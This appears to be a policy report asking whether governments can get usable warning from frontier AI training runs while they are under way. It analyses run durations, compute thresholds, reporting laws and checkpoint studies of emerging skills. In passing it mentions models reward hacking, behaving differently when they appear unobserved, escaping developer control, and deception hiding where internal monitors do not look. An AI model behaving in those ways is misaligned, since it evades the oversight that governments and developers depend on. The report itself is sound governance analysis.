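# Can governments get usable warning from a frontier AI training run while it is under way?

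## What would count as usable warning from a training run?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It can write, code, analyse data and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models through training runs. A training run is one continuous process in which a large computer cluster adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, the very many numbers that determine how the model behaves. Researchers and some officials worry that a future model could help somebody make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems on a large scale, or escape its developer's control.

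A government that shares the worry wants to hear about such a model in time to act. The developer could tell it before the run starts, during the run, or after the model is finished. A report during the run would give officials evidence about a real model before that model is complete. Whether they can use that evidence depends largely on timing, which depends on how companies build these models.

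### From raw data to released product

Developers first collect and clean data. Pretraining follows. In this first and traditionally largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text and other data. The training software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with what actually came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. It does this for billions or trillions of examples. The average error is called the training loss, and engineers watch it fall throughout the run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science written for policymakers, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

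During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's parameters at one moment. Anyone who has a checkpoint can load, run and test it like any other model.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Engineers train it further on examples from a particular field and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification, then connect it to tools such as web access. The first users are usually the developer's own staff, a phase known as internal deployment. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, estimate that this phase lasted about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and think it has since become shorter. The developer may then release the model to the public.

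These stages overlap, and developers often keep training a model after releasing it, so training has no clear end. Each stage still produces something that a developer could show to an outsider.

| Stage | What the developer does | What a government could see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses data, chips and budget | Intended size of the run, start date, a risk assessment |
| Pretraining | Trains the model to predict data | Computation used so far, training loss, test scores of checkpoints |
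| Post-training | Trains the model for tasks and for good conduct | Test scores of later checkpoints, safety incidents |
| Internal deployment | Lets staff and company systems use the model | What the model may access, logs of misbehaviour, security measures |
| Release | Gives customers or the public access | The finished model itself |

These signals differ in how much they reveal. Computation is the easiest to count. It is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the total shows how big a run is. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations, so *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) prefers "effective compute", which accounts for algorithmic efficiency, as a proxy for capability. Training loss measures how well the model predicts text, but it doesn't show whether the model could plan a cyberattack. Test scores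 from checkpoints come much closer to measuring what officials care about. However, they depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training, and testers can elicit little from a half-trained model that has never learned to follow instructions.

Unlike the other kinds of warning, safety incidents concern what a model did, not how able it is. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report, among other things, cases of reward hacking (a model finding a way to score well without doing the task) and the results of "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved.

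### Warning time against response time

A report is usable warning if it leaves the government enough time to act. Warning time is the period between the moment a government receives the report and the moment the dangerous model exists. Response time has three parts: interpretation (working out what the data mean), decision, and the time the chosen action takes to work. So the condition is

**warning time > interpretation + decision + time for the action to work.**

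The inequality also covers reports that arrive early but are uninformative. If no amount of study would let officials tell a dangerous run from a harmless one, they never finish interpreting the report, and the inequality fails no matter how early the report arrived.

In a hypothetical training run, pretraining will last 90 days, and the model will be dangerous when it ends. The developer tests a checkpoint on day 50 and delivers the results to the government on day 60, which leaves a warning time of 30 days. Officials need 10 days to interpret the scores and 14 to decide, and an order to halt the run needs another 14 to take effect. The halt would therefore take effect 38 days after the results arrive, on day 98, which is eight days after pretraining ends.

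To be usable, the report would have had to arrive before day 52. The developer needs ten days to write up its tests, so it would have had to test a checkpoint from before day 42, when the run had used less than half of its computation (assuming a steady pace). Each extra day of warning requires testing a checkpoint from a day earlier in the run, which makes the results harder, and probably slower, to interpret as evidence about the finished model. Officials can avoid this trade-off only by responding faster.

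Arms control specialists have long divided the problem in much the same way. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which separated collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the idea to two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If one secretly resumes, the total time the other takes to detect this and restart its own programme must be shorter than the time the cheat needs to catch up, unless the pause is due to end sooner anyway.

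In Gan's model, the time a cheating country would need to catch up shrinks during the pause because both countries keep accumulating chips. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A rule that cheating must be detected within a year matches the catch-up time only at the start. If cheating began a year into the pause, detection ten months later would satisfy the rule but come after the rival had caught up. Gan chose the model's inputs for illustration, so these figures are not predictions about real countries. The same mechanism applies to reports from training runs, where a fixed reporting interval gives less warning as development speeds up.

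### The nuclear standard of timeliness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons, has the best-developed version of this standard. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes its safeguards as the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. The IAEA document that sets out what members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept gives the safeguards' objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it defines neither term. Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) recounts that an expert advisory group proposed figures for both in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

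The IAEA estimates how fast a state could turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb, the "conversion time", and then inspects often enough to notice a theft on roughly that timescale. The 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary pairs the figures as follows.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
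| Pure compounds and unirradiated mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural and low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA allowed longer detection goals for states where it had concluded that no undeclared material or activity existed. Its revised glossary (IAEA, 2022) kept the conversion times and moved further towards inspection plans tailored to each state. It also redefined detection time as an estimate of the time available, for example from the diversion until the end of the path to weapon material. This is close to what this report means by "warning time".

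The top row of the table shows a weakness that matters for AI. A state could finish its metal parts in 7 to 10 days, but the goal allows a month for detection. Cochran thinks the conversion estimate is sound because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He found the monthly goal too long to ensure detection before conversion was complete, and far too short for diplomacy. The agency's staff would not even have time to write their report to its governing board, and the board would not have time to go to the UN Security Council. The inspection schedule allows time for detection but not for a response. Specialists also never quite agreed on what they wanted from timeliness. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a broad spectrum of opinion on how to define it and how much of it the system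 needed.

Safeguards are also meant to deter cheating, and deterrence can work even when detection is fairly poor. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A company that openly reports a lawful training run has little to be deterred from, so the demanding standard applies, and the report has to come early enough to change what happens.

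### When does a dangerous model exist?

The nuclear clock stops at a definite object, a set of finished metal parts. For AI, people disagree about where to stop it.

One natural deadline for usable warning is the day the developer has a finished set of weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that this day matters so much because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can then run it. During training, a government that wants to stop the model can switch off a large, conspicuous installation. Afterwards, it would have to monitor even small clusters anywhere a copy might have gone.

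Barnett thinks that ordering the developer to delete the model does not restore the situation before the model existed. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Normal training spreads copies across many chips and saves many checkpoints, and the developer could extract a copy from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. Even a developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it.

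Barnett also defines dangerous models broadly, to include models that could cause catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify into either. Under this definition, a checkpoint from the middle of the run may already count if further work could make it dangerous, so the deadline falls earlier, during the run. In the example above, if the day 70 checkpoint needed only a few weeks of post-training to become dangerous, the day 60 report would give ten days of warning instead of thirty. Barnett therefore wants restraint to come before any such model exists.

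The deletion argument is strongest between rival states, because each needs proof that the other has kept no copy. A government dealing with a company on its own soil can search buildings, question staff under oath and accept less than proof, and Barnett grants that the proposed regime is less useful to governments content with lower assurance. The point about chips applies better to domestic cases than the deletion argument does, since a stolen copy runs on the same small cluster whoever stole it. But Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it can reason for very long stretches, using it that way may still require a large cluster that a government could watch.

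The weaker view sets the deadline at release, because until then the model is still on its developer's machines and the developer can restrict, retrain or shelve it. Delaney and colleagues report a recent example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company from 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April, six weeks later. Because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, Anthropic gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release. A government that learned of the model in March would have been late by Barnett's standard but early by this one. In the invented example, if the company spends 60 days on post-training and internal use after the 90 days of pretraining, the day-60 report gives 90 days of warning against a response time of 38, so the inequality holds.

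This kind of containment depends on the developer's choices and its security, and Delaney and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure and company code. Staff sometimes use versions without the usual safety filters, and an insider could misuse a model or steal its weights. They think outsiders would probably find it no easier to steal an internal model than the weights of a public one. The choice of date therefore depends on the harm. A government worried about insiders, or about the model's own conduct inside the company, has to count from the day capable weights exist, while one worried mainly about misuse by customers can count from release.

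### Three places to get the information

Mid-run reporting has to be weighed against two alternatives. The earliest is notice of a planned run, which a government receives before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier runs. It would add risk assessments as the models become more capable and perhaps, eventually, a requirement for approval like the one for rocket launches. Notice gives the longest warning of the three, but there is no model to test yet.

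Mid-run reporting means information that reaches a government, or evaluators who report to it, while training is under way. Developers could send checkpoint scores at intervals or report findings as they arise. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers report "precursory capabilities", early signs of dangerous ones, when they first identify them and before they deploy the model. Barnett mentions a more intrusive possibility, resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses.

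Pre-release testing examines a finished or nearly finished model before the public gets it. Governments have built institutions for this, notably the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Testers get the real model, but usually for only a short time. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its public launch. By that point the weights exist, so there is no warning time left if it is measured as the time until the weights are finished.

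## How long does a frontier run last, and how much of it is left when a report arrives?

How much of a run is left when a report arrives depends on how long the run lasts and which event requires the developer to report.

### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the time developers spend training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and it had usable estimates of training duration for 38 such models. Epoch fitted a line to the logarithm of duration against publication date, then resampled the data to get a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

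Most of the visible growth comes early in that period. In Epoch's table of individual models, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, Google's PaLM took 64 days in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 95. After that the largest runs stayed close to three months. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90. If durations had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. Instead, it used about 17 times as many operations as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so xAI had far more computing power running at once. Four models are too few to show that the trend has ended, and some of the durations are estimates, but they are still a good reason to plan around three months rather than the trend line.

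The longest language-model runs in the table came from developers with much less computing power. Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took 180 days, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133. Each run used less than a fifth as many operations as GPT-4's training.

The table ends in July 2025. It also leaves out models that developers fine-tuned from existing ones, so it gives no duration for the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining. The closest example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning over 296 days. It shows that reinforcement learning can last most of a year, but it is weak evidence about how long a company trains an already capable language model, because OpenAI Five learned from scratch. A government would have to ask developers how long this stage lasts today.

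### Why a run has a ceiling

Epoch expects frontier training runs to stop getting longer at about 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If its trend holds, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

The reasoning comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants the largest possible run by a fixed date. If the developer buys chips today, it can train for longer. If it waits, the same money buys better chips. Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. The total computation is that speed multiplied by the time left until the deadline. Waiting a little longer raises the speed by the fraction g per year of waiting, and it shrinks the time left by the fraction 1/L per year of waiting, where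 L is the length of the run. The gain and the loss balance when

**L = 1/g.**

A longer run than this loses to a rival that started later with better chips.

If only chips improve, at the 2022 estimate of g = 0.28, the best length is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a developer more or less fixes its training recipe when the run begins. Including algorithmic progress raised g to 0.82 and cut the best length to 1.2 years. Epoch's newer estimates have chip performance per dollar improving by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. As continuous rates, these are 0.30 and 1.10 (their natural logarithms), so g is 1.40 and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

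When budgets are growing, a developer that has to buy all its chips at the start has another reason to wait, and at the 2022 rates its best run lasts 6.5 months. A developer that can add chips during the run doesn't need to wait for the money. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which chips arrive mid-run but the training recipe stays fixed, and found a best run of 10.2 months. The same equation gives about 6.5 months with Epoch's newer rates for chips and algorithms and budget growth left at its 2022 value. The ceiling therefore varies by several months with the assumptions. It would reach several years only if algorithms improved far more slowly than they have.

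Past runs are more consistent with the ceiling than with the reasoning behind it. New generations of chips appear every one or two years, so a developer that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually finds no better chips to buy. It can also reuse its chips or rent them out after the run, whereas the ceiling is calculated as if one run had to cover their whole price. Across 95 past runs with adequate records, the average run used chips about two and a half years old, which delivered roughly half as much computation per dollar as the newest ones. Longer runs also got more computation per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training longer but chose not to. They probably stopped for other reasons, most obviously to avoid releasing a model late.

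If so, actual durations can stay well below the ceiling while competition is intense. For a government, 8.6 months is close to the longest run it can hope for and a poor forecast of how long the next one will last.

### Bigger data centres pull the other way

The same run takes less time on a larger cluster. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data centre to be able to do more than twice as many by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin to pass 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

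Twenty-three GPT-4-sized runs amount to about 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that gave the whole Atlanta site to one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat larger than Grok 3, could finish it in about a month. Lee's figure is for separate runs side by side, so it leaves out the efficiency lost by spreading one run over so many chips, and the run would take somewhat longer.

So far the companies have mostly used extra capacity to train larger models in about the same time, but they have plenty of room to shorten their runs instead. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A company worried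 about a close rival could move chips from experiments to the final run and shorten it considerably, though its next model would suffer somewhat.

The figures also matter for what a report covers. A rule that counts only the operations in the final run takes no account of most of the computing that went into the model, including the trial runs in which a company may first see a new ability. (The shares measure spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently, so their share of actual operations is probably smaller.)

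### Which reports come during a run

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or of knowing that it will be met. A company that has reserved chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP knows this before it starts, so in practice the duty to notify can begin before the run does. If a company doesn't know until its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice is due within two weeks of that point.

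An executive order imposed a comparable rule in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), it required developers to report runs larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to disclose how they managed security and risk. The only model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch's table of training durations is Grok 3, which came out the month after the order ended.

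Later state laws set deadlines that run from other events. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The law has three deadlines that could matter during training. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

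None of these rules requires a report when a large run starts or when it passes a particular size. The quarterly summary would cover a half-trained model only if staff were already using one of its checkpoints for their work. The incident deadlines apply to an unfinished model if something goes badly wrong with it, but a run that goes smoothly leads to no incident report, however dangerous the model is becoming.

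New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on incident reports but requires them within 72 hours. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, but several runs could begin and end between two audits.

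### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set federal rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike SB 53, the bill would count the theft of weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would send summaries of the risks from internal use at least every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule with the Under Secretary. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report on a new model before or when deploying it.

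The bill wouldn't require developers to announce a run or to report that one has passed the threshold. Large developers would have to register, but the registration would list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models or training plans. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it.

Licensed outside verifiers could also give the government information about a run while it is under way. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier, which would report to the government at least every six months. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would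 have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development for 45 days by provisional order or 90 days by final order. A verifier watching a run closely could in principle raise the alarm halfway through. But the six-month minimum doesn't require such close monitoring, since a run of average length can start and finish between two reports.

None of this is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and additionally to the Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Broadband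 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preserve stricter state laws. The full text had not appeared ten days later.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The disclosure and audits could cover work on a model before it is finished. The changes reported so far don't include notice of a run's start or size. Bills lapse if Congress hasn't passed them when the new session opens on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

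| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Would it produce a report from a run that is going smoothly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or knowing that the model will | 2 weeks | Yes |
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No |
| California SB 53 | The end of each three-month period | Every 3 months | Only if staff already use a checkpoint |
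| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Regular summaries of internal use | Every 3 months | Only if staff already use a checkpoint |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Outside verifier's report on the largest developers | At least every 6 months | Possibly, if the verifier looks at the run |

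### How many days remain

Suppose a run lasts D days, uses C operations in total and proceeds at a steady pace. It passes a threshold of F operations on day

**D × F/C,**

which leaves D × (1 − F/C) days. Any delay in reporting comes off that remainder.

A run that uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ on day 20, with 80 days left. If the developer files a report two weeks later, 66 days remain. If the government instead collects reports every quarter, the crossing could fall anywhere in the quarter, so the report would arrive about 45 days after it on average, with about 35 days of the run left. Roughly one time in nine, the report would arrive after the run had ended.

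In the earlier invented example, officials needed 38 days to interpret a report, decide what to do and put an order into effect. The two-week filing would leave them enough time, while the quarterly report would on average come slightly too late.

Real runs vary more. The next table applies the EU's threshold to models that finished training before the duty took effect, using the durations and sizes in Epoch's data. It assumes that each developer waited until its run crossed the threshold and then took the full two weeks to report.

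| Model | Length (days) | Total FLOP | Day it passes 10²⁵ | Days left | Days left after a two-week filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 104 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 9 | None; the notice comes about 5 days after the run |
| GPT-4 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 | 50 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 23 | 66 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 80 | 66 |
| Grok 3 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 87 | 73 |

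Mistral Large's training run ended just above the threshold, so it was almost over by the time it crossed. The same would happen with any run planned to be slightly larger than the threshold, whether by chance or to delay the developer's report. In this group, only Grok 3 would cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, on day 26. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, one of the leading models of 2025 would never have triggered a reporting deadline set at 10²⁶.

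A two-week filing and a 38-day response take 52 days together, so a threshold report can work only if at least 52 days of the run remain after the crossing. A run shorter than 52 days can't meet that condition, however large it is. A 100-day run has to cross by day 48, which by the same formula means it must be at least 2.1 times the size of the threshold. The month-long run that the Atlanta data centre could do would cross 10²⁶ on about day 6 and leave 11 days after a two-week filing. A quarterly report would arrive before the end of that run only a little more than one time in four. A run of the same size that lasted 8.6 months would cross on about day 52 and leave about 195 days after the filing.

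A steady pace is a simplification, because runs can speed up or slow down. If a company keeps adding chips, more of the computation comes late. If its cluster grew steadily to twice its size over the 100-day example, the run would cross the threshold about a week later than day 20. Ending a run with a long stretch of reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate a great deal of text before it can learn from it. More of the computation therefore comes early, and a threshold report leaves more time than the formula gives.

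SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill both count that later training towards the threshold, which creates a different problem. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and then 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. It crosses 10²⁶ halfway through the reinforcement learning, by which time the pretrained model may have been finished for weeks. That is too late to warn officials about theft of the pretrained weights, though it still gives them some warning of what the later training will add.

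Moving the threshold changes these numbers less as runs grow. If F stays fixed while C rises, runs cross the threshold closer to the first day, as Grok 3 did under the EU's line. The report then arrives when nearly the whole run is still to come. But on day 3 the model has barely been trained, so the developer has little to test and officials learn only that a large run has begun.

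## How much can a model's dangerous abilities change before officials have read the report?

A report from later in the run describes a real model, but training continues while the developer writes up the results and officials read them, so officials always learn about an older version. How much the model has changed by then depends on how abilities grow within a single run. The figures people usually quote describe how quickly new models improve on earlier ones. That pace is easier to measure, but it can be misleading when applied to a run in progress.

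### The dispute over sudden skills

Training loss falls smoothly during pretraining, but individual skills may not improve as smoothly. The debate about this began with comparisons between models of different sizes. In 2022 Wei and colleagues plotted test accuracy against size for several families of language models, including GPT-3 and PaLM. On some tasks, small models did no better than guessing, but accuracy rose steeply beyond a certain size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they defined "emergent abilities" as those that could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

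Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If its success rate on each step rises from 70 to 80, 90 and then 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3 to 11, 35 and then 60 percent. The pass-or-fail score seems to jump even though the model improves steadily on each step. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which finer measures showed this kind of progress before a skill appeared.

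This is only partly reassuring for a government. A cyberattack succeeds only if every step works, so the danger can rise steeply even if a model improves gradually at each one. Testing the steps separately may still give a warning.

Some sudden jumps in ability may be real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, attributes apparent jumps to how the ability is scored, to the model's limited size, or to a new mechanism forming inside it. It recommends trying finer-grained scoring and different prompts before accepting that a skill emerged suddenly.

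### What successive checkpoints show

Researchers need checkpoints to measure how much a model's dangerous abilities change during a training run, and frontier developers generally keep theirs private. Most of the evidence comes from open models with published checkpoints, chiefly EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten runs of each size, with different random starting values, and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of each 143,000-step run. They gave the checkpoints a short prompt, such as a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat, and looked for the first one that rated the right continuation most likely. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue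 the sequence. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it sooner on average.

The probability that a model assigned to the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a finer measure than pass or fail, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the jump. The two checkpoints were 0.7 percent of the run apart, which would be about 15 hours in a 90-day run.

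A model can learn individual skills suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth. If it learns thousands of small skills at different moments, the average over all of them still improves smoothly. A broad exam would show the same steady progress, so it would not reveal when the model learned any one skill.

Skills tend to appear in a similar order across models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four open families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They took about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one) and ran 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or drawing a logical conclusion. They dated each skill to the first checkpoint that passed a fixed accuracy, and compared the order in 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged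 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first, and arithmetic in several steps came late. The orders agreed much less when they instead dated each skill by when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such tasks to see whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. That would help officials if a dangerous skill needed simpler skills that appear first. They tested the idea by building tasks out of simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. A missing component makes the combined skill unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

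A smaller model is a better guide to the order in which a larger model learns skills than to when it learns them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using thirty prompts for each measurement. The last skill to appear was finding the right label when the prompt had used that label only once. The larger model could do this with 67 percent accuracy by 630 billion tokens, about a sixth of the way to its last tested checkpoint. The smaller one had still not learned it after 4 trillion tokens. A developer that relied on the smaller model to predict the larger one would have missed the skill.

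### Signals inside the model

Changes inside a model might signal a coming skill even when its test score does not. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for such a signal in small models trained on an artificial language. The skill was induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it usually forms a component that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting values and recorded when this component's strength passed a set threshold.

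The component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15 percent of training. An alarm based on the loss curve was just as good at ranking the runs by when the skill arrived, but it went off only 50 steps beforehand, when the jump had already begun. The slow early improvement in the models' test scores did not help predict when the skill would arrive. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new models with a different design or a different language, and its predicted intervals contained the actual arrival time in 19 of 20 runs.

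However, the signal was easy to trigger falsely. Howe built a language in which the early component was useful for other reasons and trained ten models that couldn't learn induction from it. All ten produced false alarms. Combining the component with an early improvement in behaviour removed the false alarms, but Howe could design that combination only because researchers already understand how induction works.

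Across 80 runs, Howe's alarms went off about 84 percent of the way to the skill's appearance. Nobody has shown that the same fraction holds for dangerous skills in frontier models. If it did, the alarm for a skill that appeared on day 60 would go off around day 51, nine days ahead. The invented government from the earlier example needs 38 days to respond, so it would have enough warning only if the skill appeared after about day 240, long after most frontier runs would be over.

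Howe's paper is a single-author preprint on very small models, and it covers only skills with a known internal precursor. Other skills may have no observable precursor. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses mathematically how models learn to copy. It finds that with the standard form of attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter, copying starts discontinuously, "with no precursor signal". With a simplified form, growing fluctuations come first. This doesn't necessarily contradict Howe, who watched a different component that forms earlier. But it means an observer has to know which part of the model to watch, and nobody has identified that part for the skill of planning a network attack.

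The absence of alerts from an internal monitor is also weak evidence that a model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, gives the example of a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could be in the other 70 percent.

### Nobody has tracked dangerous skills this way

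The checkpoint studies above tested harmless skills, such as repetition, translation and simple logic, in models far smaller than today's frontier models. None tested whether a checkpoint could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Models pick up some of their hazardous knowledge during pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models trained on ordinary data with models trained on data from which developers had removed material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower on a proxy test of such knowledge, and no better than chance on questions that asked for the missing part of a text. Their general knowledge hardly suffered. The comparison shows where the knowledge came from, but it can't show whether an unfiltered model acquires it gradually, or when.

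A developer that tested a frontier checkpoint for these skills would probably underestimate its abilities. A model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions may have learned an answer but fail to give it, or give it in a form that an automatic marker rejects. Baherwani and colleagues found a skill that was nearly in place before it showed up in a model's performance. They took the last checkpoint before the skill appeared and replaced the attention patterns of 16 components with those from the next checkpoint. The earlier model then performed almost as well as the later one.

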